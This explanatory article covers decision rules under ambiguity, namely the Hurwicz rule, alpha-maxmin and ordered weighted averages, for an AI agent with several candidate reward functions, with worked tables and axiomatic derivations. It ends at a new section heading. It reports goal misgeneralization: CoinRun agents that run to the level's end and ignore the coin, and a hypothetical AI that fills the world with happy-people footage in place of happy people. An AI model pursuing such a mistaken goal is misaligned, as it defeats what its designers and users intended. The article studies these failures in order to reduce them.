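# Alpha-maxmin and the Hurwicz rule: setting how pessimistic an AI agent is about which reward is right

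## Choosing a policy when several reward functions fit the evidence

The Hurwicz rule and alpha-maxmin are rules for making decisions without reliable probabilities. Both score each option by a weighted average of its worst and best possible results, with a weight called alpha that sets how much the worst result counts. Economists developed them for human choices, but they also apply to an AI agent whose training leaves it with several candidate reward functions and that must act before anyone can say which is right.

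The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. An *agent* is a system that observes its situation and acts in it. Its *policy* is the rule it acts by, which gives for every situation the action to take, or the probability of taking each one. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, depending on the state the agent was in, what it did and what state followed. The *value* of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect to collect by following it, with later rewards usually counting for a little less than earlier ones. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the standard definition, which in simplified notation is

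V(π, R) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over random outcomes. The reward function R assigns the rewards r₀, r₁ and so on to successive steps. Value depends on R as well as on π, so the same policy can be excellent under one reward function and worthless under another.

### How one goal becomes several

Training covers a limited range of situations, in which many features of the world occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, so people could define death by the heart. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient out of bed the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.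 Franklin and colleagues call this *model splintering*. The features bundled into a concept no longer occur together, so the old label no longer settles what the concept covers. *Concept extrapolation* is the attempt to extend the concept to the new situations while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a goal, the first step is to generate its possible extensions, and the second is to choose among them.

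Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote that primer and was then running the company Aligned AI, gives the most relevant example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose designers want an AI to make people happy, and they train it on videos of happy people, with videos of sad people as the low-reward examples. The goal "produce videos of happy people" fits the training data perfectly, since the data contain only videos, and an AI pursuing that goal might fill the universe with footage. The intended goal also fits, provided the AI has a decent model of the world outside the videos. Armstrong thinks such an AI would find the intended goal without much trouble, because happy humans explain the footage far more simply than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would. He calls this a strong belief and says he has not proven it. If the intended goal is not among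 the candidates, no method of choosing between them will help, and Armstrong regards getting it included as most of the difficulty.

The same thing happens with a trained agent in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training the coin is always at the far right, so "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" give identical rewards. Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first showed, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that when the coin is moved, the agent runs to the end of the level and typically ignores the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated this in *Goal Misgeneralization* and also found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found it wherever it was.

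That fix requires training situations where the goals diverge and the reward signal is reliable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a more systematic version, in which an adversary seeks out the situations where the agent falls furthest short, protects against learning the wrong goal. They assume the reward signal in those situations is reliable, but acknowledge that it may not be in practice. If nobody can supply a reliable signal, the agent still has several possible goals and no evidence to choose between them.

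The same problem arises in training language models. Developers often train a reward model on human judgements of which answers are better, then train the language model to score well on it. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reported that reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different rewards when used in this second stage. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), drawing on earlier work, also states that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider systems that infer a reward function by watching an expert. For these systems, even complete knowledge of how the expert behaves leaves a set of reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well,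 and these can call for different policies in a new environment.

A *candidate reward* is a reward function that fits the training evidence and may be the one the designer intended. The *candidate set* contains every candidate the agent still treats as possible.

### Three candidates and three policies

Armstrong's case, with one more candidate, makes an example small enough to work by hand. Under R1 the agent earns reward when people are happy. Under R2 it earns reward when videos show happy people, and under R3 when people report being happy. Happiness, footage and reports all went together in training. The agent now has more freedom and can choose among three policies:

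- *Stage videos*: produce as much footage of smiling people as possible, and leave everyone's life as it is.
- *Help and film*: work on what makes people unhappy, and record some of the results.
- *Keep to routine*: go on doing what it did in training.

The values below are invented, and they assume that a point under one candidate is worth a point under another.

| Policy | R1: people are happy | R2: videos show happy people | R3: people report being happy | Worst value | Best value | Average |
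|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage videos | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Help and film | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Keep to routine | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The routine scores 4 under all three candidate reward functions because it stays close to the behaviour seen in training. All three fit what happened in training, so they give similar scores to behaviour close to it.

An agent that weights the candidates equally and maximises the average picks Help and film, which has an average of 5, against 4 for each of the other two. *Maximin* picks the policy with the highest *worst value*, the lowest value a policy receives under any candidate. Here that is Keep to routine. *Maximax* picks the policy with the highest *best value*, which is Stage videos because it receives 10 under R2. The three rules pick different policies from the same table, and the differences don't come from what the agent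 knows about the world.

### Risk, ambiguity and the trouble with averaging

Help and film looks like the sensible choice, but choosing it by the average means weighting the three candidate reward functions equally. That amounts to giving each a probability of one third, and the agent may have no grounds for doing so.

Decision theorists distinguish risk from ambiguity. In *Decision Theory*, Richard Bradley uses "risk" for situations where the decision-maker knows the probabilities of the outcomes and "ambiguity" for those where she is partly ignorant of them, though he warns that writers draw these lines in different places. For an agent with several candidate rewards, *ambiguity* is uncertainty for which it has no single probability distribution. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment illustrates the difference. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in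 an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference, because the probabilities of red and black would both have to be below one half.

Subjective expected utility, the orthodox theory, treats ambiguity (unknown probabilities) the same way as risk (known probabilities). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* explains, when probabilities are unknown, the decision-maker uses her own degrees of belief. Some machine learning research does this for rewards. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places one probability distribution over the possible reward functions and trains a policy against it, which treats ambiguity about the reward as risk.

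Maximising the average of the candidate reward functions can work. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) built an agent that looked at new levels without any reward information and generated both the hypothesis that its goal was the coin and the hypothesis that it was the right-hand end. Their "prudent" version maximised the average of the two and got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. A conventionally trained agent, which had settled on the wrong goal, got it in 59.13%, and a policy of always heading right got it in 55.50%. When a human picked out the correct hypothesis, a single bit of information, the figure rose to 71.70%. This was one game with two candidates, and the algorithm that generated them is proprietary to the company that ran the test. The agents that generated hypotheses also kept learning in the new levels, which the conventional agent did not, so averaging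 may not explain the whole gain.

Equal weights are easy to accept with two clearly distinct hypotheses, but harder to defend when it is unclear how to count the candidates. Suppose the designer of the happy-videos agent notices that "videos show smiling people" also fits the training data, and adds it as a fourth candidate with the same values as R2. Stage videos now averages 5.5, Help and film 4.5 and Keep to routine 4, so the agent switches to staging videos because a near-duplicate has joined the list. Making the two video candidates share one third of the weight restores the old answer, but it requires a judgement about which candidates are really the same, which the training data do not settle. Armstrong describes an image-sorting task in which every picture shows two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each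 curve of each digit would also sort the pictures. The data therefore support hundreds of candidates, and which of them are worth keeping apart depends on what the system encounters later.

Lazzati and Metelli find a larger form of the problem. The most popular prior in their field spreads probability evenly over all reward functions whose entries lie between −1 and 1. They show that this seemingly neutral prior makes some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has observed the expert. They propose a family of priors designed to treat the policies the expert might demonstrate evenly. That is a reasonable choice, but a designer still has to decide what the prior should treat evenly.

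### Between the two extremes

Maximin and maximax avoid these problems because neither uses a probability for any candidate. Adding the duplicate of R2 to the table changes neither choice. Designers use the pessimistic extreme in practice. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), on training language models from preference data, builds an ensemble of reward estimates and optimises a worst-case reward across it, minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy.

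The drawback is that each rule ignores nearly all the values in the table. If the value of Help and film under R1 rose from 7 to 1,000, a maximin agent would still keep to its routine, because the value under R2 would still be 3. With the original values, the agent gives up 3 points if R1 is right and 1 if R3 is, in order to get 4 rather than 3 if R2 is right. A maximax agent is just as insensitive to low values. It stages videos because doing so scores 10 under R2, and it would still stage them if the value under R1 fell from 0 to a catastrophic level.

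Lazzati and Metelli make a similar complaint about existing methods, calling best-case ones "overly optimistic" and worst-case ones potentially "overly conservative". They score each policy by how far it falls short of the best available policy under the same candidate reward function, whereas maximin and maximax use the policy's value itself. In the happy-videos table, this change makes little difference at the pessimistic end. Keep to routine has a largest shortfall of 6 and the other two policies have 7, so a cautious agent would still keep to its routine. At the optimistic end, Stage videos ties with Help and film because each is the best policy under at least one candidate.

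A designer who distrusts both extremes and cannot defend a probability for each candidate reward function has reason to look for a rule that gives the worst value some of the weight, but not all of it. Such a designer would hope to see help and film chosen. Neither extreme selects it, even though it is the best of the three policies under R1 and R3 and tolerable under R2.

Armstrong also proposes that an agent unsure which candidate reward function is right should pursue a conservative mix of them. He points out that people do something similar, because most of what they value has diminishing returns. Nobody can say how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but almost any answer people would give leads to a world with both art and people. In the happy-videos case, he hopes the agent would make plenty of videos and also make plenty of people happy. One version he mentions adds up the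 logarithms of the candidates. He expects that asking a human to decide between them will be only a stopgap for current systems.

No such mix works for some candidate sets. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked Armstrong about a case in which one candidate is the exact reverse of another, so that nothing counts as good under both. If a policy has value v under the first candidate, it has −v under the second. The average is zero for every policy, so the agent is indifferent between all its options. A policy's worst value is −|v| and its best is |v|, so maximin favours policies that achieve nothing under either candidate, while maximax favours those with the largest effect in either direction. Armstrong grants that conservative combination does not really work for strictly opposed values. He would rather keep such candidates out of the set unless the evidence points to a reversal. Goals that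 differ without being opposed, like the three in the table, are much easier to combine.

Even for these, Armstrong describes conservative combination as "more a placeholder than a full method", and he does not say how conservative the mix should be. An agent using such a mix could give the worst value so much weight that it never leaves its routine, or so little that it stages videos.

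## The Hurwicz rule and the axioms behind it

In February 1951 Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, proposed a rule for decision-makers whose evidence is too thin to support probabilities. He set it out in a three-page discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, *A Class of Criteria for Decision-Making under Ignorance*. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew traces this history in a blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. Applied to an agent with several candidate rewards, the *Hurwicz rule* gives each policy π the score

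H(π) = α × (worst value of π) + (1 − α) × (best value of π)

and chooses the policy with the highest score. Alpha is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the rule is maximin, and at α = 0 it is maximax.

Sources differ on whether alpha is the weight on the worst value or the best. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) puts it on the worst value and calls it the pessimism index. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) puts it on the best value, so an alpha of 0.8 describes a pessimist in the first paper and an optimist in the second. In Pettigrew's follow-up post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, the text puts alpha on the worst value, but the formula below it puts alpha on the best. The formula above puts alpha on the worst value, so a higher alpha means more pessimism.

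### Switch points

In the happy-videos example, Stage videos has a worst value of 0 and a best value of 10, so it scores 10 − 10α. Help and film, with 3 and 7, scores 7 − 4α. Keep to routine has a score of 4 for every α.

| Policy | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage videos | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Help and film | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Keep to routine | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

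The rule chooses Stage videos when alpha is below 1/2, Help and film when it is between 1/2 and 3/4, and Keep to routine when it is above 3/4. A value of alpha at which the chosen policy changes is a *switch point*. The rule can choose Help and film, the compromise policy that neither maximin nor maximax chooses, but only if the designer sets alpha between 1/2 and 3/4, a quarter of its range.

The jumps are easier to see on a graph with each policy's worst value on the horizontal axis and its best value on the vertical axis. Stage videos is at (0, 10), Help and film at (3, 7) and Keep to routine at (4, 4). Points with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope −α/(1 − α), and the winner is the last policy the line touches as it moves up and to the right. When alpha is small, the line is nearly flat, so the winner is the highest policy, Stage videos. The line steepens as alpha grows, and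 the winner changes when the line is parallel to the segment joining two neighbouring policies. This happens at α = 1/2 for the segment from Stage videos to Help and film, which has slope −1, and at α = 3/4 for the segment from Help and film to Keep to routine, which has slope −3.

Only policies at the outer corners of the diagram can win. A fourth policy at (1, 8) would lose at every alpha, even though none of the three original policies beats it on both worst and best value. Stage videos outscores it when alpha is below 2/3, and Help and film outscores it when alpha is above 1/3. A set of n policies has at most n outer corners, so it has at most n − 1 switch points. Changing alpha between switch points has no effect on behaviour. In this example, raising it from 0.51 to 0.74 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.74 to 0.76 sends the agent back to its routine.

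One policy outscores another at every alpha exactly when both its worst value and its best value are higher. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) proposes ranking options only in that case, using sets of probability distributions to find the worst and best expectations. The designer would then not have to choose alpha, but all three happy-videos policies would be unranked, since each gain in the worst value comes with a loss in the best.

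The switch points depend entirely on the values. Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, compares an action worth between 4.8 and 6.0 with one worth between 4.7 and 950. Their scores are 6 − 1.2α and 950 − 945.3α, so the second wins for any alpha below 944/944.1, or about 0.9999. Pittarelli thinks most people would also choose the second action, and considers it an advantage of the rule that alpha allows this. But an alpha of 0.99 sounds extremely cautious, and here it makes the agent behave almost like an optimist. If the 950 came from a mistaken candidate reward, like the one that counts footage of happy people, the agent would still pursue it.

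### Mixtures, split effort and opposed rewards

The switch points at 1/2 and 3/4 assume that the agent must commit to one of the three policies. Suppose it can also choose between policies at random, staging videos with probability 1/5 and helping with probability 4/5. This mixture has an expected value of 5.6 under R1 and 4.4 under R2 and R3. Its worst value of 4.4 is higher than the routine's 4, so even a fully pessimistic agent would prefer this mixture to the routine. If every mixture of the three policies is available, only the switch point at 1/2 remains. The agent stages videos below it and uses this same mixture at every level of pessimism above it.

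A simpler case makes the reason plain. An agent has one unit of effort to divide between two goals, each of which is the whole of what one candidate rewards. Returns are linear, so a share x spent on the first goal is worth x under the first candidate and leaves 1 − x under the second. Call the smaller of the two shares m. The worst value is m, the best is 1 − m, and the score is

αm + (1 − α)(1 − m) = (1 − α) + (2α − 1)m

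If alpha is above 1/2, the score rises with m, so the agent splits its effort equally. If alpha is below 1/2, the score falls with m, so the agent puts all its effort into one goal, but the rule doesn't determine which. At exactly 1/2, every division ties. The agent has infinitely many policies, but alpha can select only two kinds of behaviour, so 0.6 and 0.9 produce the same result.

With diminishing returns, alpha has a gradual effect over part of its range. If the value of effort is its square root, then for any alpha up to 1/2 the best share m for the less favoured goal satisfies m/(1 − m) = (α/(1 − α))². That share is a tenth at α = 1/4, a fifth at α = 1/3 and half at α = 1/2, and it stays at half for higher values of alpha. Armstrong's hope that an agent would pursue a sensible mix of candidate rewards also relied on diminishing returns. In this example, the mix depends more on the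 curvature of the returns than on the exact alpha.

Filan's example of a candidate reward and its exact reverse also turns on the value 1/2. With v and −v as a policy's two values, its score is

−α|v| + (1 − α)|v| = (1 − 2α)|v|

When goals are strictly opposed, an agent with any alpha above 1/2 therefore makes the same choice as maximin, which is to achieve nothing. With any alpha below 1/2, it makes the same choice as maximax, which is the largest effect in either direction. At 1/2 it is indifferent, as it is under averaging, so no value of alpha produces a moderate response.

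### Deriving the weighted average from an interval

A worst value and a best value can be combined in many ways, and a weighted average needs some defence. One defence starts with an agent that knows only that a policy's value lies between a lower bound w and an upper bound b. It needs a score f(w, b) for the interval, and it accepts three requirements:

- Raising either bound never lowers the score.
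- Adding a constant to both bounds adds the same constant to the score.
- Multiplying both bounds by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.

The third requirement makes f(0, 0) equal to twice itself, so it must be 0. By the second, f(c, c) = c for any number c, which means that a value known for certain scores exactly what it is worth. Every other interval is the interval from 0 to 1, stretched to length b − w and shifted by w. The second and third requirements therefore give

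f(w, b) = w + (b − w) × f(0, 1)

If we write f(0, 1) as 1 − α, this becomes αw + (1 − α)b, which is the Hurwicz formula. The first requirement implies that f(0, 1) lies between f(0, 0) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1, so α also lies between 0 and 1.

The designer can therefore fix alpha with a single comparison, by deciding which certain value is exactly as good as a policy that might be worth anything from 0 to 1. If that value is 0.3, alpha is 0.7, and the three requirements determine the score of every other interval. Maskin's proof uses the same comparison to fix the weight.

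The requirements are convenient, but they exclude attitudes a designer might reasonably have. Someone who accepts a gamble between 0 and 1 may want much more caution when the range runs from 0 to 1,000, and the third requirement rules that out. Pettigrew reports that Hurwicz cared less about fixed weights than about the family of rules that depend only on the two extremes. He mentions rules in this family whose weights change with the gap between the extremes or with their ratio. A weight that depends on the gap generally violates the requirement about multiplication, and one that depends on the ratio generally violates the requirement about addition. Both requirements concern changes to every value at once, so rescaling a single candidate reward can still change the agent's choice.

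Urenda and Kreinovich, in *Economic Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, derive the same formula by asking what an investor should pay for a gain known only to lie in some interval. The price should lie within the interval and should not fall when either end rises. Two investments should also cost the same whether the investor buys them separately or as a package whose interval runs from the sum of the lower ends to the sum of the upper ends.

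That last condition suits unrelated investments better than policies judged by the same candidate rewards. If an agent could collect the values of both Stage videos and Help and film, the package would be worth 7 under R1, 13 under R2 and 7 under R3. Its range is 7 to 13, narrower than the 3 to 17 obtained by adding the separate intervals, because each policy does well where the other does badly. At α = 0.75 the policies score 2.5 and 4 separately, a total of 6.5, but the package scores 8.5. Urenda and Kreinovich recognise that gains may be related. They consider every possible relation between the two gains, apply the rule again to the resulting range of prices, and recover the original price. This resolves the problem for an investor who knows nothing about the relation, but not for an agent whose table of values shows exactly how the gains are related.

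### Why only the extremes should count

Reducing a policy to an interval takes for granted that nothing between the worst and best values matters. Hurwicz tried to prove this in a second Cowles paper at the end of 1951. Kenneth Arrow later helped him improve the result, and they published it as *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972). When they republished the paper in 1977, they described their aim as a characterisation of complete ignorance, in which no prior information singles out any state of nature. They also did not assume a fixed list of states. For an agent unsure of its reward, the candidate rewards play the part of the states. Their four axioms, which Denœux and Maskin both set out, then read as follows:

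- *Consistency across menus.* If the menu of policies shrinks and some of the policies that were optimal remain, those and no others are optimal on the shorter menu.
- *Relabelling.* Renaming the policies or exchanging the names of the candidates makes no difference.
- *Duplicates.* If two candidates give the same value as each other to every policy, deleting one of them makes no difference.
- *Dominance.* If a policy is optimal, so is any available policy whose value is at least as high under every candidate.

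Denœux uses an investment example to show that two familiar rules violate these axioms. One stock pays 49, 70 or 2 in three economic scenarios, and another pays 22, 76 or 25. Equal-weight averaging favours the second, by 41 to 40.3. Splitting the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, changes the averages to 42.5 for the first stock and 36.25 for the second, so the investor switches stocks because of a fact that affects neither. This violates the duplicates axiom, and a near-copy of R2 caused the same problem for the averaging agent.

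Minimax regret, the rule that minimises the largest shortfall from the best option available in each scenario, fails the axiom about menus. With the rest of Denœux's stocks on the menu, the first stock has a largest shortfall of 26 and the second 27, so the rule favours the first over the second. Adding a stock that pays 0, 100 and 0 raises the first stock's largest shortfall to 30 and leaves the second's at 27. The rule now favours the second over the first, even though it would not choose the new stock, whose largest shortfall is 49. The Hurwicz rule does not pick the first stock at any alpha, because the second has a higher worst payoff, 22 against 2, and a higher best payoff, 76 against 70.

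Pettigrew gives a short proof that, under axioms of this kind, only a policy's lowest and highest values matter. A policy's values under three candidates can be written as a triple, such as (0, 0, 10) or (10, 10, 0). Each of these two policies has the same value under the first two candidates, so the agent can merge those candidates and compare (0, 10) with (10, 0) instead. These pairs differ only in the names of the candidates, so they are equally good, and so are the original triples. Relabelling also makes (10, 10, 0) as good as (0, 10, 10), so (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good. By dominance, any policy (0, x, 10) with x between 0 and 10 is at least as good as (0, 0, 10) and no better than (0, 10, 10). All such policies are therefore equally good, whatever the value of x.

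The merger is the decisive step. If an agent may merge or split candidate reward functions at will, it cannot give any weight to how many of them favour a policy, so two candidates that give a policy 10 count for no more than one.

Later authors reached the same conclusion from different premises. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (Giang, 2012) presents a theorem by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe that treats an option as the set of values it might have. The theorem assumes that replacing a value in the set with a higher one never makes the option worse, and that the ranking is continuous. Take the set {0, x, 10}. It approaches {0, 10} both as x falls towards 0 and as x rises towards 10. For any x in between, the option must rank between these two limits, which are the same, so the value of x cannot matter.

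*A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) avoids the continuity assumption, which makes little sense when an option has only a few discrete outcomes. It too starts from sets of outcomes with no list of states, which, as the authors point out, discards information. For example, one action might give the best of four outcomes in one state and the third best in another, while a second action gives the second best and the worst. The first action is better in each state, but the sets alone don't show this. An agent with a list of candidate rewards can compare the actions under each candidate, so it has more information than the paper's theorem assumes.

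### From the extremes to a fixed alpha

The four Arrow–Hurwicz axioms allow any ranking of (worst, best) pairs in which raising either number never makes a policy worse, so the ranking need not be a weighted average. Ben Larbi and colleagues give the example of a rule that compares worst values first and uses best values only to break ties. For values that are never negative, an agent could also multiply the two extremes, which involves no alpha. In the happy-videos example, the products are 0 for Stage videos, 21 for Help and film, and 16 for Keep to routine, so this agent would choose Help and film.

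The product rule can rank two policies differently after the same amount is added to every value. It ranks a policy with values (1, 1) above one with values (0, 10), by 1 to 0, but if every value rises by 10, it ranks the second higher, by 200 to 121. Maskin rules this out by also requiring that choices stay the same when all values are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. He further requires that an agent never choose a policy that is worse than another under every candidate. He proves that there is then some alpha for which every chosen policy has the highest Hurwicz score.

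The theorem also allows the rule that compares worst values first, since each policy it selects is also optimal under maximin; the rule only breaks ties that maximin would leave. Adding a continuity condition excludes it. Under this condition, if a policy remains optimal through a series of problems whose values converge, it must also be optimal in the limit. Only the Hurwicz rule then remains, a result Maskin credits to John Milnor, whose *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared several decision criteria by their axioms. The axioms do not determine which alpha to use.

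Another of Milnor's conditions would fix alpha at 1. It requires that if two policies are optimal, a policy whose value is halfway between theirs under every candidate must be optimal too. Take (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0), which tie because they differ only in how the candidates are labelled. The halfway policy is (0, 5, 5). It scores 5(1 − α) and the others score 10(1 − α), so it loses at every alpha below 1. Maximin ranks all three equally. This may trouble a designer who wants an agent to hedge between plausible goals, because any optimism makes the agent avoid some hedges. The rule does favour an equal split in the effort example whenever alpha exceeds 1/2, but that split also raises the worst value, which the halfway policy here does not.

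Stoye (2011) axiomatised the Hurwicz rule in a setting closer to the agent's. His decision-maker faces several possible models of the world, each with objective probabilities for outcomes. The decision-maker maximises expected utility within a model but has no probabilities for the models themselves. Similarly, an agent can calculate a policy's expected reward under each candidate reward without having probabilities for the candidates. Stoye characterises Bayesian averaging, minimax, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret within this one framework, so one can choose between them by comparing their axioms.

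He finds, for example, that the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern selects minimax regret over maximin. Independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. The Hurwicz rule violates this, because the policies (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 0) tie, but mixing each half and half with (0, 10, 0) produces (0, 5, 5) and (0, 10, 0), which do not tie unless alpha is 1. Minimax regret satisfies independence, but adding or removing an unchosen option can reverse the choice between two others. That seems the more practical worry for an agent whose available policies keep changing, which gives the Hurwicz rule some advantage over regret.

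### The trouble with ignoring intermediate values

The hardest premise to accept is that intermediate values don't matter. Suppose an agent has 100 candidate rewards. One policy is worth 0 under one candidate and 10 under the other 99, while a second policy is worth 10 under one candidate and 0 under the other 99. Both have a worst value of 0 and a best value of 10, so both score 10(1 − α) and they tie for every alpha. Examples like this go back to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook, and most people find the tie absurd when they first see one.

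Pettigrew's counterexample needs only three states. In the happy-videos table, Help and film is worth 7, 3 and 5. An improved version worth 7, 3 and 6.9 would be better if the third candidate is right and just as good otherwise, but it would have the same score at every alpha. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance, and by the paper's definition the improved version dominates the original. The Arrow–Hurwicz dominance axiom is weaker because it allows the two policies to tie.

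Strengthening the axiom to require a strict preference for the improved version makes the axioms contradictory. The merger argument implies that (0, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 10) are equally good, while strict dominance implies that the second is better. Pettigrew notes that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson reached the same conclusion independently, and both blame the axiom that lets an agent merge candidates. A reader of Pettigrew's post concluded instead that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weight the middle cases, and so has no adequate decision rule. Jaffray and Cohen (1980) found in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance* that rules whose choices do not depend on how the states are described must sometimes make indifference intransitive. An agent using such a rule could be indifferent between a first policy and a second, and between the second and a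 third, but not between the first and the third. Since the merger argument relies on a chain of indifferences, giving up transitivity would block it, but would also make the agent's preferences harder to predict.

A practical remedy is to discard dominated policies before computing scores, as Denœux does in his investment example. That would remove the original Help and film once the improved version was available. It doesn't help in the case with 100 candidates, where neither policy dominates the other. It also makes the agent's choices inconsistent across menus. From a menu of (0, 0, 10), (0, 10, 10) and (10, 0, 0), the agent discards the first policy, which the second dominates, and the other two tie as optimal. If (0, 10, 10) then becomes unavailable, (0, 0, 10) is no longer dominated and ties with (10, 0, 0), though under the axiom only (10, 0, 0) should be optimal.

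The merger axiom applies regardless of where the candidates came from, but the objection is more serious for some sources than for others. In Armstrong's image-sorting task, each curve of each digit supplies another candidate. If the 99 candidates that favour the first policy are 99 such curves, their number is an arbitrary result of how the candidates were described, and the agent is right to ignore it. But if they are 99 substantially different accounts of what the designer wanted, ignoring their agreement discards evidence.

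The objection is also weaker for some continuous candidate sets. Suppose the designer's goal is known to be a weighted sum of two rewards, with an unknown weight between 0 and 1. A policy's value is then linear in the weight, so its values under the two rewards determine all the values in between. Two policies with the same worst and best values therefore cannot differ in the way the 100-candidate policies do.

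### Pettigrew's generalised rule

For cases where the middle does matter, Pettigrew proposes a rule with more weights. List a policy's n values from lowest to highest, v₁ to vₙ, and score it by

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

where the weights are not negative and sum to 1. Each weight belongs to a rank, so α₁ always multiplies the policy's lowest value, whichever candidate produced it. The Hurwicz rule is the special case in which α₁ is alpha, αₙ is 1 − α and every weight in between is 0. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Denœux discusses the same family under the name *ordered weighted averages*.

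If every weight is positive, improving any value raises the score, so the generalised rule no longer conflicts with strict dominance. It also gives different scores to the two policies in the 100-candidate example. With a weight of 0.5 on the worst value, 0.3 on the best, and the remaining 0.2 spread evenly over the 98 ranks between them, the policy that does well under 99 candidates scores 5, and the one that does well under a single candidate scores 3.

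Pettigrew derives the rule by dropping the merger axiom and adding three requirements, on continuity, rescaling and sums. Under the last, if a and b are equally good, and so are a′ and b′, then a + a′ and b + b′ are equally good. This is too strong. With two candidates, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good by relabelling. Adding (1, 0) to both makes (2, 0) and (1, 1) equally good, which requires 2α₂ = 1 and so forces the two weights to be equal. The same reasoning works for any number of candidates, so the axioms as he states them permit only the plain average. Unequal weights become possible if the sums requirement applies only when the policies being added rank the candidates in the same order. Pettigrew's proof still works with this restriction, because it only adds policies of that kind.

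This extra freedom means the designer must choose n − 1 weights for n candidates instead of one, and choose a new set whenever the number of candidates changes. Denœux describes a method by Ronald Yager that needs only one number, a degree of optimism, which equals 1 − α for the Hurwicz rule. Of all the sets of weights with the chosen degree of optimism, the method picks the most even one, meaning the one with maximum entropy. For three values and a degree of optimism of 0.2, the weights are about 0.68 on the lowest, 0.24 on the middle and 0.08 on the highest. With those weights, Keep to routine scores highest in the happy-videos example, with 4, against about 3.8 for Help and film and 1.3 for Stage videos.

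Giving weight to the middle ranks makes the number of candidates matter again. At a degree of optimism of 0.5, Yager's weights are equal, so the agent averages over the candidates and chooses Help and film. If the near-duplicate of R2 is added to the candidate set at the same degree of optimism, the agent goes back to staging videos.

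## Alpha-maxmin over a set of priors

The Hurwicz rule suits an agent that knows nothing about which candidate reward is right, but designers usually know something. The designer of the happy-videos agent may be confident that R1, the goal she had in mind, is at least as probable as R2, without being able to give a probability for either. Averaging requires those probabilities, and the Hurwicz rule would ignore her judgement. Alpha-maxmin can use a partial judgement like hers because it works with a set of probability distributions.

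### Candidate rewards as states

Economists describe a decision under uncertainty by its states and its acts. A *state* specifies everything relevant that the decision-maker doesn't know, and an *act* is an option described by what it yields in each state. For an agent unsure of its goal, the state is which candidate reward is right. Each policy is an act, and its row in the table of values lists what it yields under each candidate reward.

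A *prior* p assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n candidates. The expected value of a policy π under that prior is

Eₚ(π) = p₁V(π, R₁) + p₂V(π, R₂) + … + pₙV(π, Rₙ)

The *prior set* P contains every prior the agent treats as admissible. *Alpha-maxmin* gives each policy the score

A(π) = α × (lowest Eₚ(π) over p in P) + (1 − α) × (highest Eₚ(π) over p in P)

and chooses the policy with the highest score. Economists call the rule α-MEU, for α-maxmin expected utility. As Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, note, they often interpret P as the ambiguity a decision-maker perceives and alpha as her attitude towards it. The theorems assume that P is closed and convex, which means that it includes its own boundary and every blend of two of its members.

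If P contains every distribution over the candidates, alpha-maxmin is the Hurwicz rule. An expected value is a weighted average of the policy's values, so it can't fall below the worst of them, and it equals the worst when p puts all the probability on the candidate that gives that value. The same reasoning applies to the best value. If P contains a single distribution, the lowest and highest expected values are equal, so α has no effect and the agent maximises expected value. At α = 1, only the lowest expected value counts, and alpha-maxmin becomes the *maxmin expected utility* rule of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989).

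### A prior set for the happy-videos agent

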